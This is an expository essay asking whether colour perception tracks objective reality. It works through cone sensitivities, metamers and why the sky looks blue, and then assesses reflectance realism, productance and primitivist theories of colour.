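# Does Colour Perception Track Objective Reality?

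## How light becomes a seen colour, with the blue sky as the example

Colour perception is the ability to tell lights and surfaces apart by the mixture of wavelengths they send to the eye, and to experience the differences as red, yellow, blue and so on. Physicists study the light, physiologists study the eye and brain, and psychologists study people's judgements about what they see. Philosophers ask what colours are. Some hold that they are physical properties of objects, others that they are relations between objects and perceivers, and others that they exist only in experience.

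Scientists have leaned towards that last answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Color* (1997), Galileo, Newton, Maxwell and Helmholtz all denied that physical objects have the colours we ordinarily take them to have, and many present-day authorities agree. In 1999 the psychologist Stephen Palmer listed "The sky looks blue because it is blue" among beliefs that everybody holds and that are fundamentally mistaken. In his view, colour belongs to our visual experiences and is "not a physical property of those objects or lights", although physical properties of objects and lights cause the experiences.

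People often put the view more loosely, saying that the blue of the sky is a division the visual system imposes and not a feature of the light. That statement combines at least four different claims. The first is that light has no colour of its own, so the colours we see are constructed. The second is that the boundaries between colours are arbitrary, since nothing in a continuous range of wavelengths marks where green stops and blue starts. The third is that colours are relative to perceivers, so what is blue to one eye need not be blue to another. The fourth, usually introduced with "therefore", is that colour experience is an unreliable guide to what is out there.

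The reliability of colour experience depends on whether it tracks some feature of the world, meaning that it varies with the feature and would have been different had the feature been different. It could do this without resembling the feature, and even if colour categories are partly arbitrary or depend on the observer. Radioactive rock does not click, but a Geiger counter clicks faster when the radiation is stronger, so a prospector does well to trust it. Map-makers choose more or less arbitrarily to draw a contour every ten metres, but the contours still show the hill's shape correctly. Whether a town counts as nearby depends on where the speaker lives, but distances are still real. Finding out whether colour experience tracks anything requires following the light into the eye.

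Newton is usually cited for the first claim. In the 1718 edition of the *Opticks*, transcribed by the Newton Project, he calls rays red-making and blue-making, and explains why: "For the Rays to speak properly are not coloured." He then grants the rays "a certain power and disposition to stir up a Sensation" of one colour or another, and grants bodies a disposition to reflect some rays more copiously than others, though readers tend to stop before this part. He compares colour to the sound of a bell, which is a trembling in the metal, then a motion in the air, and a sensation only in the hearer. If Newton is right, nothing in light resembles the experience of blue, but light has a stable power to produce that experience. He had just shown that rays separated by a prism kept their colour through every further refraction and reflection he tried.

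### What a cone can and cannot signal

The spectrum of a light is the amount of energy it carries at each wavelength. Human eyes respond to wavelengths between roughly 400 and 700 nanometres (billionths of a metre). Light confined to a single narrow band, called monochromatic light, looks violet at the short end and red at the long end, with blue, green, yellow and orange in between. Light in ordinary life is rarely monochromatic. Sunlight, skylight and the light reflected by a tomato all have energy across the whole range, in different proportions.

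Two kinds of receptor in the retina absorb light that enters the eye. Rods work in dim light. Cones work in daylight and provide nearly all colour vision. In *Human color vision and the unsaturated blue color of the daytime sky*, Glenn Smith (2005) gives the peak sensitivities of the three cone types as 570 nanometres for long-wavelength (L) cones, 543 for middle-wavelength (M) cones and 442 for short-wavelength (S) cones. L cones are most sensitive to light that looks yellowish green, so it is a mistake to think of them as red detectors. Each type responds to a broad range of wavelengths, and the L and M sensitivity curves overlap over most of their length.

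A single cone signals only how strongly light has excited it, so its response can't distinguish weak light at a wavelength it is more sensitive to from strong light at a wavelength it is less sensitive to. In Smith's example, one unit of monochromatic light at 570 nanometres excites an L cone exactly as much as two units at 513 or two units at 623, although a person sees these lights as yellowish green, green and reddish orange respectively.

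Another cone type responds differently to each of these lights. *Color Matching and Color Discrimination* (Vivianne Smith and Pokorny, 2003) tabulates the sensitivities of all three cone types on a common scale, and by its figures the same three lights excite an M cone by about 0.32, 0.52 and 0.07. Wavelength can therefore be recovered only by comparing the responses of different cone types.

For a light with a full spectrum the same principle applies at every wavelength at once. Take the energy the light carries at one wavelength, multiply it by the cone's sensitivity there, do the same at the next wavelength, and add everything up. For the L cones, with $I(\lambda)$ for the light, $L(\lambda)$ for the sensitivity and $K_L$ for a constant that sets the scale, this gives

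$$R_L = K_L \int L(\lambda)\, I(\lambda)\, d\lambda$$

and the M and S cones have equations of the same form with their own sensitivities. A spectrum can take any shape whatever, so describing one fully may take hundreds of numbers. The cones hand on three. Any difference between two lights that leaves all three sums unchanged is lost at this point, and no later processing in the brain can bring it back from the light alone.

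### Different lights that look the same

Lights that differ physically but have the same effect on each of the three cone types are called metamers. In an example Newton observed, a mixture of red and yellow rays looks just like the pure orange from a prism, but a second prism separates the mixture into red and yellow and leaves the pure orange unchanged.

The textbook case is the Rayleigh match, after the physicist Lord Rayleigh, who described it in 1881. Smith sets it up with three lamps and a white screen. One lamp throws monochromatic light of 580 nanometres, which looks yellow. The other two throw light of 640 nanometres, which looks red, and 540, which looks green, and where their beams overlap the viewer sees yellow. The task is to find how bright the red and the green must be for that yellow to be indistinguishable from the first. S cones hardly respond to any of the three wavelengths,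 so only two conditions remain. The mixture has to excite the L cones as much as the yellow light does, and likewise the M cones:

$$L(580)\,Y = L(640)\,R + L(540)\,G$$

$$M(580)\,Y = M(640)\,R + M(540)\,G$$

That makes two equations for two unknowns, the ratios $R/Y$ and $G/Y$. In Smith's solution, the red light has to be 1.64 times as intense as the yellow, and the green 0.605 times as intense. Solving the same equations with Smith and Pokorny's sensitivities, which are based on different measurements, gives 1.68 and 0.60.

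| Light | Intensity | L-cone excitation | M-cone excitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 640 nm (red) | 1.68 | 0.2750 | 0.0195 |
| 540 nm (green) | 0.60 | 0.3395 | 0.2360 |
| The two together | | 0.6145 | 0.2555 |
| 580 nm (yellow) | 1 | 0.6145 | 0.2555 |

The mixture contains no light at 580 nanometres. A viewer who calls both patches yellow is still seeing normally, and it would need explaining if someone with normal vision saw a difference. Smith tested the match with real lamps set to the calculated values and found it fairly good, though most people could improve it for their own eyes with a small adjustment.

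Matches of this kind obey strict rules, which the mathematician Hermann Grassmann set out in 1853. The match survives if the same light is added to both sides. It also survives if both sides are doubled, at least until the light is bright enough to bleach the pigment in the cones. More surprisingly, Smith and Pokorny point out that the match holds even when a coloured surround, or a few moments spent looking at a coloured field, changes how the two patches look, with both changing together. A match therefore shows which lights the cones cannot separate, but not what the matched patches look like.

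A colour match also depends on the viewer's particular cones. Rayleigh found that nearly everyone needed much the same proportion of red to green light to match a yellow light, but that a few people, including the physicist J. J. Thomson, needed a quite different one. People who lack either L or M cones have no single matching proportion, and can match the yellow with the red light alone or the green light alone. Two lights can therefore be metamers for one person and look plainly different to another without either person being mistaken, which supports the claim that colours are relative to perceivers, at least at the level of the receptors.

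### Why the sky is blue and not violet

The usual explanation of the blue sky covers only what happens outside the head. Sunlight enters the atmosphere with energy at every visible wavelength, and air molecules scatter short wavelengths far more than long ones. In 1871 Rayleigh derived the law that, for particles much smaller than the wavelength, scattering is inversely proportional to the fourth power of the wavelength. Light of 400 nanometres therefore scatters about nine times as strongly as light of 700. In 1899 he showed that air molecules are enough to account for the effect, without the fine water droplets that Newton had supposed. When we look at clear sky away from the sun, we see this scattered light, which is rich in short wavelengths, and textbooks conclude that this is why the sky is blue.

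The conclusion does not follow, because under the same law violet light of 420 nanometres scatters about 1.6 times as strongly as blue light of 470. Sunlight is slightly weaker at 420, but not by enough to make the scattered blue light stronger than the violet. Smith remarks that, on the physics alone, "we could equally well say that the sky is violet". One could even say that it has no particular colour, since skylight contains every wavelength that a rainbow does.

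Smith looked for a simpler light that would be a metamer of the sky, made by mixing monochromatic light with white light that has equal energy at all visible wavelengths. The two unknowns are the wavelength of the monochromatic light and the ratio of white to monochromatic light. The mixture must excite the three cone types in the same proportions as the sky does, and matching the proportions of three numbers takes two equations. For an ideal sky, determined only by sunlight and Rayleigh's law, Smith found just one solution with a positive amount of white light. The wavelength is 474 nanometres, which people call blue, and the ratio is 0.049.

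Real skies differ from the ideal, so Smith repeated the calculation with a spectrum measured overhead on a clear day in Maryland. That sky had noticeably less energy at the shortest wavelengths than the theory predicts. The result hardly changed, at 476 nanometres and a ratio of 0.063, because the S cones are not very sensitive where the two spectra differ most. The computer scientists Weiss and Springer (2026), in *What Color is the Sky?*, ran the search with their own program and got 479 nanometres. They also found that no mixture of violet and white light matches the sky for a human eye, which rules out violet.

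The ratio of 0.049 understates the white light's share of the mixture because it compares intensities at a single wavelength. The white light has energy at every visible wavelength, while the blue has energy only in a band 10 nanometres wide. Over the whole visible range, the white carries about 1.47 times as much power as the blue, which is why the sky is a pale blue. Colour scientists express paleness as purity, which runs from zero for white to 100 per cent for monochromatic light. Lee (1994), in *Twilight and daytime colors of the clear sky*, found purities of only 3 to 23 per cent in a clear sky near the horizon over Pennsylvania. The theoretical maximum for a clear sky is 42 per cent.

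Smith also proposed a demonstration in which lamps cast blue and white light on a screen in the calculated ratio, and the audience agrees that the result looks like the sky. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the audience compares the screen with a memory of the sky. The calculation depends on the cone sensitivities, not on the demonstration, and shifting those sensitivities by a dozen nanometres either way would still give a blue.

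Rayleigh scattering in the air explains only part of the spectrum of skylight. Ozone also absorbs light around 600 nanometres, in the orange, which makes the remaining light bluer. Lange, Rozanov and von Savigny (2023), in *Revisiting the question "Why is the sky blue?"*, modelled how far the colour of the sky moves away from white with and without ozone. Ozone accounts for about 3 per cent of the blue overhead when the sun is high, and 66 per cent when the sun is on the horizon and its light crosses far more of the upper atmosphere. A person who watches the zenith from noon to sunset sees blue throughout, although its main cause changes from scattering to ozone absorption, a difference the cones discard.

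The spectrum of skylight slopes upward towards the violet, and to human cones it is equivalent to pale light of 474 nanometres. Other cones would match it to a different wavelength. Weiss and Springer generated random three-cone visual systems and found some for which the sky matches light of 540 nanometres, which people call green, and others for which it matches 580, which people call yellow. For real animals they used a standard formula for the shape of a cone's sensitivity curve, and got 431 nanometres for the chicken, 409 for the gecko, 395 for the honeybee, 473 for the dog and 467 for the human. The difference between dog and human is too small to interpret, because the formula's human figure is 12 nanometres below the 479 that measured human cones gave. For the chicken, which has four cone types, the match is only approximate.

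Weiss and Springer take these results to show that physics alone does not determine the sky's perceived colour, and for matching lights they are clearly right. The results do not show what a bee experiences. Light of 395 nanometres looks violet to people, but the calculation does not imply that it looks violet to bees. Nor do the results mean that bee or human vision is unreliable. If the sky's spectrum changes enough to alter the cone sums, each animal's cones register the change, though the two species respond differently and miss different changes. Whether the sky also has a colour of its own, beyond its spectrum and these responses, is a question for those who think colours are properties of objects.

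The calculation shows that the sky looks like pale light of 474 nanometres, but not why light of 474 nanometres looks blue. Smith takes the colour from a chart of what average observers call each wavelength, which is proper in a physics lesson but does not explain the experience. Smith and Pokorny acknowledge the limit. Colour matching can reveal the absorption of the cone pigments with great precision, and for the same reason it cannot reveal what the retina and the brain do next.

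### From cone signals to hues

It is well established that cells in the retina next compare the responses of the different cone types. Two comparisons matter for colour, one of L against M and the other of S against L and M together. Vision scientists call these cone-opponent signals and write them L–M and S–(L+M). The sensitivities of L and M cones overlap so much that most lights excite both, and the difference between their responses carries information that is hard to extract from their separate outputs.

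How these signals become the colours that people see is far less clear, partly because seen colours have a structure of their own. They vary in hue, which is what changes between blue and green; in saturation, which is how vivid a colour is; and in lightness, which is how light or dark it is. The noon sky has a blue hue and a low saturation. Newton found that adding white sunlight to the colour of a single ray lowers its saturation in this way, making it more dilute without changing it into another colour. Four hues seem special, and they are called the unique hues: pure blue, green, red and yellow. *Cone Photoreceptor Sensitivities and Unique Hue Chromatic Responses* defines them as hues that contain no part of one another, so unique blue has no green, red or yellow in it. Orange looks like a blend of yellow and red, and purple like a blend of red and blue, so they count as binary hues.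 *Unique Hues* treats each unique hue as a family of shades, with unique red including every pink, brown and greyish red that has no blue or yellow in it.

In the nineteenth century the physiologist Ewald Hering proposed that the brain has a red–green channel and a blue–yellow channel, and that a unique hue appears when one of them is in balance. These channels match the two cone-opponent signals poorly. The 2023 paper *Pattern forming mechanisms of color vision* reports that the wavelengths people pick out as unique hues correspond only roughly to the ones that isolate a single cone-opponent signal. For example, when researchers plot colours with the two signals as axes, pure yellow falls between the axes. The paper also reports that there is no consensus on how or where the brain combines the two signals into a hue.

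The 2022 paper *Cone opponent functional domains in primary visual cortex* uses imaging to study the first stage of visual processing in the brain's cortex. It describes patches of tissue where neurons combine the two signals roughly as colour judgements would lead us to expect, with neighbouring neurons preferring neighbouring hues. This looks like the start of the missing step. But according to the 2024 paper *Unique yellow shifts for small and brief stimuli in the central retina*, the number and nature of the channels behind colour appearance are still open to debate, and nobody has identified their neural basis. Some researchers now doubt that the four unique hues deserve their special status at all.

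Colours can also be mapped by how they look, without reference to neurons. In a colour space, the more two colours differ in appearance, the farther apart they are, so canary yellow lies close to the other yellows and far from every blue. For people with normal vision, this space is usually a double cone, with white at one tip, black at the other and the hues in a circle around the middle. *Spaces in the Brain* points out that the possible responses of the eye's three types of cone cell form a cube. Neither the double cone nor the cube directly represents the spectrum of light.

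Hues form a circle, although wavelengths run along a line with violet and red at opposite ends. On the circle, violet and red are joined by the purples, which Newton made by mixing red and violet rays and found to be unlike the colour of any single kind of ray. Light of 400 nanometres is not physically close to light of 700. The closeness appears only once a visual system has processed the light. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts this pattern of resemblances among the facts that any theory of colours as physical properties has to explain, and has trouble explaining.

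## The view that colours are properties of objects

A ripe tomato's redness seems to be a property of the tomato, much as its roundness does. Colour realists think that redness and roundness are both properties of the tomato. They accept physiologists' findings about cones but reject the conclusion that Palmer and many others draw from them. Realists disagree about what redness is. Reflectance realists identify it with a way of reflecting light, which an instrument can measure. Primitivists think it is a simple property of the tomato that the language of physics cannot capture.

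### Why reflectance is the best physical candidate

*Color realism and color science* (2003), by the philosophers Alex Byrne and David Hilbert, is a standard defence of reflectance realism. Byrne and Hilbert ask whether tomatoes, strawberries and radishes really have the distinctive property that they all appear to have, and what that property is. They admit that their answer is probably a minority opinion among colour scientists. Their question is about what we see, not how people use the word "red", and they compare it with the study of digestion. People call the cooking oil Olestra a food, although it has no nutritional value, and they don't call beer a food, but a biologist who wants to know what humans can digest doesn't need to consider how people use the word "food".

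Byrne and Hilbert start from the idea that visual experience represents the world as being a certain way. To someone looking at a tomato in good light, there appears to be a red, bulgy thing on the table. The experience is accurate if there is such a thing, and to some extent an illusion if there isn't. On this view, anyone who holds that no physical object is coloured must hold that every experience of a coloured object is an illusion. Byrne and Hilbert think this position is odd but coherent, so they look at why people believe it.

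One reason, they suspect, is that people confuse the properties of an experience with the properties it represents. An experience of a tomato is an event, presumably in the brain, and it is no more red than the word "red" is. Palmer treats colour as a property of our visual experiences, but the thing that looks red is the tomato. People also confuse a property with the conditions for detecting it. A thermostat detects that a room is below 65 degrees only if someone has set the dial correctly, but that does not make the room's temperature depend on the dial. Similarly, we need eyes and a brain to see colours, but it does not follow that the colours themselves depend on eyes and a brain.

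Neither point shows that tomatoes are red. An eliminativist, who thinks that nothing outside the mind has the colours we experience, can accept both and say that experience represents a property nothing has. The realist needs a property that tomatoes do have and that experience could plausibly represent. Byrne and Hilbert look for it along the path from lamp to eye. It has to belong to the surface, because the tomato looks red and the light between the tomato and the eye does not look like anything. It also has to survive a change of illuminant, since a tomato looks roughly the same colour in a sunny garden and a lamplit kitchen, and the visual system has to be able to recover it from three cone signals. Reflectance meets all these conditions. A tomato reflects long wavelengths better than short ones in both the garden and the kitchen, and it keeps this disposition in a closed refrigerator.

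The search assumes that colour experiences are often accurate, so it cannot by itself persuade an eliminativist. Byrne and Hilbert acknowledge this. They claim only to make their view credible, because there is no agreed theory of what makes a brain state represent one property rather than another. Some philosophers think that, roughly, a state represents whatever regularly causes it. If they were right, and a kind of reflectance regularly caused experiences of red, reflectance realism would need little further argument. Byrne and Hilbert find no such theory convincing and do not rely on one. Their search better supports the more modest conclusion that experiences of surface colour vary with reflectance, which even an eliminativist can accept.

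Davida Teller, a vision scientist who commented on the article, thought that nothing beyond the modest conclusion was at stake. In her view, vision scientists need to study reflectances, neural signals and perceived colours and try to find the rules that connect them, and deciding which of the three to call "colour" does not help. She wrote that Byrne and Hilbert's argument that the tomato is red if the experience is accurate "reeks of God and unicorns". Her complaint is fair in that no measurement would change if the two sides swapped vocabularies, but whether experience misrepresents tomatoes is not a question about vocabulary. Byrne and Hilbert compare the inquiry to asking whether salt is sodium chloride, where it takes investigation to find out that two different descriptions refer to the same thing.

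### How many different curves can be one colour

Metamers stand in the way of simply identifying each colour with a reflectance. Write $\rho(\lambda)$ for the reflectance of a surface and $E(\lambda)$ for the illuminant. The light that reaches the eye at each wavelength is the product of the two, so the L cones respond by

$$R_L = K_L \int L(\lambda)\, E(\lambda)\, \rho(\lambda)\, d\lambda$$

and the M and S cones respond by equations of the same form. Two surfaces with reflectances $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ match under this illuminant if

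$$\int L(\lambda)\, E(\lambda)\, [\rho_1(\lambda) - \rho_2(\lambda)]\, d\lambda = 0$$

and if the same holds with the M and S sensitivities in place of $L$. The two curves can differ a great deal at every wavelength, as long as the differences cancel in all three sums.

The Rayleigh match gives an easy example. Suppose surface A reflects half the light at 580 nanometres and none at other wavelengths, while surface B reflects 84 per cent at 640 nanometres, 30 per cent at 540, and none elsewhere. Real surfaces have smoother reflectance curves, but the arithmetic works the same way. Both surfaces are lit first by a lamp that emits one unit of energy at each of the three wavelengths, then by a redder lamp that emits two units at 640. The cone sensitivities come from Smith and Pokorny's tables, and the S cones can again be left out.

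| Surface | Lamp | L-cone excitation | M-cone excitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Equal energy | 0.307 | 0.128 |
| B | Equal energy | 0.307 | 0.128 |
| A | Redder | 0.307 | 0.128 |
| B | Redder | 0.445 | 0.138 |

Under the first lamp, surfaces A and B look the same yellow, although they reflect no wavelengths in common. If that yellow were a particular reflectance, it would have to be A's, B's or one of countless others, and there is no good reason to choose any one of them.

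Byrne and Hilbert accept the objection and change the theory slightly, so that a colour is a type of reflectance, meaning a set of curves. One exact shade of yellow is the set of all curves that give the same three cone excitations. This set includes A and B, so the two surfaces are the same colour. They point out that they would have needed types even if there were no metamers, because two purple objects seldom have the same reflectance, so purple has to be a large and varied set.

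Byrne and Hilbert also sketch how to mark out the larger sets. Imagine an object under a light with equal energy at every wavelength. The object has some red in it if the light it reflected would excite L cones more than M cones, and some green if it would excite M cones more than L cones. It has some blue in it if the light would excite S cones more than L and M cones together, and some yellow if it would excite them less. The greater the difference, the more of that hue there is. They present this as a simplification, and use it to answer an argument eliminativists have emphasised, based on the unique hues. The rule depends only on how an object would affect cones in a specified light, so an object can satisfy it when nobody is looking.

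The words "in a specified light" matter, as the last two rows of the table show. Under the redder lamp, surface B excites the L cones about 45 per cent more than before and A does not change at all, so B now looks more orange than A. Byrne and Hilbert note that any two objects that differ in reflectance will fail to match under some illuminant. Whether A and B belong to one type therefore depends on the light used to sort them. A commentary on the article, *Imprecise color constancy versus color realism* (2003), proposes as a friendly amendment that the types be defined by one canonical illuminant and the coordinates that lighting engineers use for colours. Byrne and Hilbert had already rejected those coordinates, partly because they do not reflect how alike two colours look, but their own sketch also relies on a chosen light. Noon sunlight and a household bulb would sort some surfaces differently,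 and there is no physical reason to prefer either. The choice is arbitrary, like the choice of ten metres for the contours on a map, but the surfaces really do meet whichever standard someone picks.

### Whether a grouping made for human eyes is real

Byrne and Hilbert concede that their reflectance types are "quite uninteresting from the point of view of physics". The reflectance curves in a single type may have nothing in common except their effect on human cones, and physics alone would provide no reason to group them. Many people conclude from this that colours are subjective.

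Byrne and Hilbert reply that a property can interest only humans and still be real. Rubies and garnets would have had their type of reflectance even if humans had never evolved. They compare this to the Standard Observer, a 1931 table of average human colour-matching that assigns three coordinates to any reflectance under a given light. Experimenters derived the table from human judgements, but garnets had their coordinates before it was published. Hilbert called the position "anthropocentric realism" in the subtitle of a 1987 book.

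The philosopher Robert Van Gulick tested this reply with an invented case. Adam lists four properties: being made of sulphur, being made of iron, being made of table salt, and being spherical. He counts anything with at least one of them as belonging to a single type. An iron magnet would belong to this type even if Adam had never lived, so the type does not depend on him in the sense that Byrne and Hilbert care about. But a magnet and a salt crystal have nothing interesting in common except that both have a property on Adam's list. Van Gulick suspects that the reflectances in each type are likewise united only by their relation to human perceivers.

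Byrne and Hilbert challenged their opponents to explain why an account of colour should mention perceivers when accounts of shape do not. Square things are disposed to look square, but we don't conclude that squareness is a disposition to look square. Van Gulick replies that shapes take part in many causal regularities that involve no perceivers, whereas reflectance types probably take part in none. Being red may therefore be more like being beautiful than like being square.

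There may be exceptions, since the abstract of *The autonomy of colour* promises "good straight scientific laws of colour". An obvious candidate is that black things get hotter in the sun than white ones, whether or not anyone sees them, but heating depends on the total energy a surface absorbs, and blackness is only a rough sign of that. Around half the energy in sunlight is infrared, which cones do not detect, and paint makers sell black pigments that reflect infrared and stay noticeably cooler than ordinary black. Van Gulick is therefore right about this example, at least.

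The comparison with Adam's list is less fair in another respect. Surfaces of one type share three weighted sums, and these sums vary smoothly. A small change in a reflectance curve changes the sums only slightly, if at all, whereas no quantity varies continuously from being made of sulphur to being a sphere. Engineers measure the sums with colorimeters, which can be little more than three filters and a light sensor. The colorimeter alone would not persuade Van Gulick, who already imagines Adam building robots to detect things on the list. But because the sums vary smoothly, colours are useful as evidence in a way that membership of the list could never be. If two patches look different side by side on the same plain background and in the same light, their reflectances differ, though patches that look the same may also have quite different reflectances. Byrne and Hilbert cite reasons to think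 that such matching pairs are uncommon among natural objects, although modern dyes and paints produce many of them. Two leaves of the same green therefore probably have similar reflectances, but two painted toys of the same green may not.

Van Gulick's objection shows that the boundaries between colours depend more on us than the boundaries between shapes do. It does not show that colours are constructed, and Van Gulick does not claim that it does. Byrne and Hilbert can accept this, and they apply the same idea to other species. A single surface belongs to infinitely many reflectance types. Goldfish, with their different cones, may detect one type and humans another, and both can be right about the same stone. Which types are detected depends on the perceiver, but the stone has them all anyway. This explains away some apparent disagreements about colour, but not those between two people with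 normal vision, which are a harder problem for the theory and provide the main argument for relationalism.

Another difficulty for this view is that the same surface can look like different colours to one perceiver. The psychologist Dejan Todorović drew physically identical grey rings on light and dark backgrounds, which made them look like different greys. If colours are types of reflectance, a surface that reflects 20 per cent of the light has only one true shade. Todorović can't say whether a ring appears in its true shade against the light background or the dark one, and doubts the question has an answer.

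Byrne and Hilbert discuss the related example of brown. A patch that looks brown against a light background looks orange against a dark one, and nothing ever looks brown unless something lighter is visible with it. They argue that the orange is often the illusion, because the light from an isolated patch does not contain enough information to determine its reflectance, so the visual system needs the rest of the scene. This is a sensible reason to trust an ordinary view over an isolated one, but it does not help us choose between two ordinary backgrounds. For such cases, Todorović suggests that we stop asking which ring looks the shade it is. The rings have the same reflectance but look different, so we know the comparison is wrong without deciding which ring, if either, looks right. Tracking requires accuracy about samenesses and differences, which is less than reflectance realists claim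 for colour perception.

### Lamps, filters and the sky

A traffic light is red because of the light it emits, and a glass of beer is golden mostly because of the light that passes through it. If colours were only types of reflectance, we would be wrong about the colours of lamps, stained glass and sunglasses nearly all the time. Byrne and Hilbert find this implausible. They also reject the view that lamps have one kind of redness and tomatoes another, because a lamp, a filter and an opaque surface can look exactly the same colour.

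Their solution is a broader property, which they call productance. The productance of a surface is its disposition to produce light in a certain proportion to the light that falls on it, whether by reflecting, emitting or transmitting it. Take a surface that reflects a fraction $r$ of the light at one wavelength and also emits light of intensity $e$ at that wavelength. If the incident light has intensity $i$, its productance there is

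$$\frac{r\,i + e}{i}$$

A tomato emits no light, so $e$ is zero and the ratio is just $r$, its reflectance. For a lamp that reflects a tenth of the light falling on it and emits 90 units, the ratio is 9.1 under 10 units of light, 1 under 100, and 0.19 under 1,000. A lamp therefore has a productance only relative to some illuminant. Byrne and Hilbert stress that this does not make its colour depend on the light that happens to be shining. The lamp has the same productance relative to daylight at midnight as at noon, just as a parked car has a top speed.

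The definition works, but it is a strained way to describe a lamp, because the ratio divides the lamp's output by a light that plays no part in producing it. It also makes the lamp's colour depend on the choice of reference light. Relative to a dim one, the red emission dominates the ratio, and relative to a bright enough one, the ratio approaches the reflectance of the lamp's glass, which might be grey. Byrne and Hilbert introduce productance but return to reflectance for the rest of the article, for simplicity. They still considered productance important, since *Color realism redux* (Byrne and Hilbert 2003), their reply to the commentators, describes the view they are defending as "productance physicalism".

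Filters need a further adjustment. A piece of red glass lying on black cloth sends very little light back to the eye, so measuring only the light it reflects would miss its redness. Byrne and Hilbert propose lighting the glass equally from the front and the back, then measuring all the light that leaves the front, including the light that came through. They treat a glass of beer as a stack of such filters.

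The same method can be applied to the sky, a deep layer of air that scatters sunlight. Suppose, as a rough approximation, that the layer absorbs nothing and sends back 10 per cent of the light at 450 nanometres and 2 per cent at 680. It then lets through 90 and 98 per cent respectively. If the light comes only from one side, the returning light is five times as strong at 450 as at 680, and looks blue. If the layer is lit equally from both sides, as Byrne and Hilbert do with the red glass, the light leaving each face is the light returned from that side plus the light transmitted from the other. This adds up to 100 per cent at both wavelengths, so clear air measured like a filter has no colour, except for a slight tint from the ozone.

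So productance does not make the sky blue if we define it as Byrne and Hilbert do for filters. A realist could define it differently for the sky, with light coming only from the sun's side and measured away from the sun's direction. The noon sky is blue under that definition. But late in the evening the same air, with the same disposition to scatter light, sends orange light from near the horizon, so its colour would depend on the arrangement as well as the air. For surfaces that reflect differently in different directions, Byrne and Hilbert average over all directions and accept that objects such as peacocks' tails will often produce colour illusions. By the same policy, the blue of the sky would also be an illusion.

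Alternatively, the sky's colour could be a relation between the air, the sun and a place to look from. Blue would still be outside the mind, since a camera in the right place records the excess of short wavelengths. But "the sky is blue" would not be a simple statement about an object, as "the tomato is red" is meant to be. Someone might say instead that the light is blue, but Byrne and Hilbert leave the colour of light out of their theory. They mention the view that light has no colour because we don't see it, but see other things by means of it.

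### Colours as simple properties

PhilPapers, an index of philosophical work, defines primitivism as the view that colours are primitive properties, which cannot be analysed further and are neither physical properties nor dispositions to affect perceivers. Realist primitivists think that objects have these properties, while others think that nothing does. Byrne and Hilbert compare the realist view with the usual attitude to electric charge. Physicists can describe what charge does, but they do not explain it as being something else.

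John Campbell's "A Simple View of Colour" (1993) set out the realist version of this view that others have since developed. Campbell holds that redness is the ground of a tomato's disposition to look red, not the disposition itself, and that anyone who sees a tomato properly can see what redness is. Campbell remarks that people could hold this view even if they did not believe in atoms. In *A Naïve Realist Theory of Colour* (2016), Keith Allen holds that colours are independent of minds and are not physical properties. In a review of the same title, Benbaji explains that the first claim makes the theory realist and the second makes it naive.

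In *Colours as Observational Properties*, which summarises this part of the book, the second claim is that colours are not identical with any property that only the vocabulary of the physical sciences can describe, such as a reflectance or an arrangement of molecules. Allen does not think this makes colours supernatural. Joshua Gert also defends primitivism in *Primitive Colors* (2017), but starts by asking how people come to use colour words as they do. Gert thinks a good answer gives colours a place in the natural world without reducing them to anything.

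Anyone who knows purple, blue and green can see that purple is more like blue than like green. This is not obvious from typical reflectance curves for the three colours, and Byrne and Hilbert need their rule about cone excitations to recover it. A primitivist can say that the resemblance holds between the colours themselves, as it appears to. Watkins (2005), in *Seeing red, the metaphysics of colours without the physics*, argues that treating colours as simple, intrinsic properties of objects combines the advantages of the rival theories. On this view, colours cause our experiences of them, as reflectance realists say, and we can learn how they resemble one another by casual observation, as dispositionalists say.

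Some people go further and hold that seeing a colour tells us everything about its nature, a thesis Mark Johnston named Revelation. According to *Color Primitivism*, the thesis often comes up in discussions of the view. If an ordinary experience of canary yellow reveals the whole nature of canary yellow, and the experience reveals nothing about reflectance, then canary yellow is not a type of reflectance. But seeing something rarely reveals its whole nature. People saw water for thousands of years without finding out that it is made of hydrogen and oxygen. That canary yellow seems simple is weak evidence that it is simple, unless there is some special reason to think that vision reveals the natures of colours but not of liquids.

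A reader of Allen's blog post *What Are Colours?* asked how colours relate to the physical properties that seem to go with them, and whether the correlation could be a coincidence. A theory of colour should not make it one, since changing a dye's absorption enough also changes its colour. *Color Primitivism* describes the obvious solution, which is that for each colour there is a type of reflectance that necessitates it, so no object could have the reflectance and lack the colour. A stronger version adds that no object could have the colour without the reflectance. On both versions, the yellow of surface A is a further property, distinct from the way the surface reflects light but guaranteed by it.

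### Whether simple colours could cause anything

This extra property invites an objection that goes back at least to the philosopher John Mackie in the 1970s. We see a tomato's colour only if the colour helps to cause our experience. Yet the tomato's pigments, the light they reflect, our cones and our brain seem to account for the experience completely. If redness is none of these, either it has no effect, or every experience of red has two complete causes, as when two assassins each fatally shoot a man at the same moment. It would be a strange coincidence if that happened every time anyone looked at a tomato. If redness has no effect, we don't see it and have no reason to believe that tomatoes have it. Watkins regards this as the major obstacle to the theory.

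The objection threatens a belief that most people hold. In *How To Speak of The Colors*, Johnston includes among our core beliefs about canary yellow that a thing's being canary yellow sometimes explains why we see it that way. A primitivist who gave up this belief could still preserve how colours look, but would no longer have a good reason to call them visible.

Roberts (2014) offers a partial reply in *Open your eyes*, a doctoral thesis defending primitivism. We can explain our perceptions of tables by talking only about particles, but it does not follow that there are no tables. Similarly, explaining colour experience without mentioning colours does not prove that nothing is coloured. This is right, but it shows only that the argument falls short of proof. People who believe in tables usually think that a table is just particles in a certain arrangement, whereas a primitivist cannot say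 that redness is just reflectance.

Campbell's more ambitious answer is that explanations at different levels do not have to compete. A physical explanation of why the tomato looks red traces the particular process from pigment to brain. An explanation that cites the tomato's redness identifies what would have made a difference to how it looked. With another pigment the tomato would still have looked red, as long as it was red, and if it had been green it would have looked green. The philosopher Stephen Yablo, whose work Watkins also draws on, gives the example of a pigeon that has learned to peck only at red things. When shown a scarlet triangle, it pecks. The triangle's being scarlet was enough to produce the peck, and its being red was not a second, independent cause. But its being red explains the peck better, because the pigeon would have pecked at a crimson triangle too.

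Campbell later put the point in terms of interventions and used it against an example of Locke's. Locke observed that pounding an almond turns its clear white into a dirty colour, though a pestle can change only the almond's texture. This seems to show that nobody can act on a colour directly, and so that the common idea of colours as causes is mistaken. Campbell holds that conscious attention to colour presents it as an aspect of things that we can single out and change, and that thinking about what such changes would bring about is part of grasping what colours are. Painters change the colour of a door only by putting pigment on it, just as cooks change the temperature of a soup only by making its molecules move faster, and nobody concludes from this that temperature has no effects.

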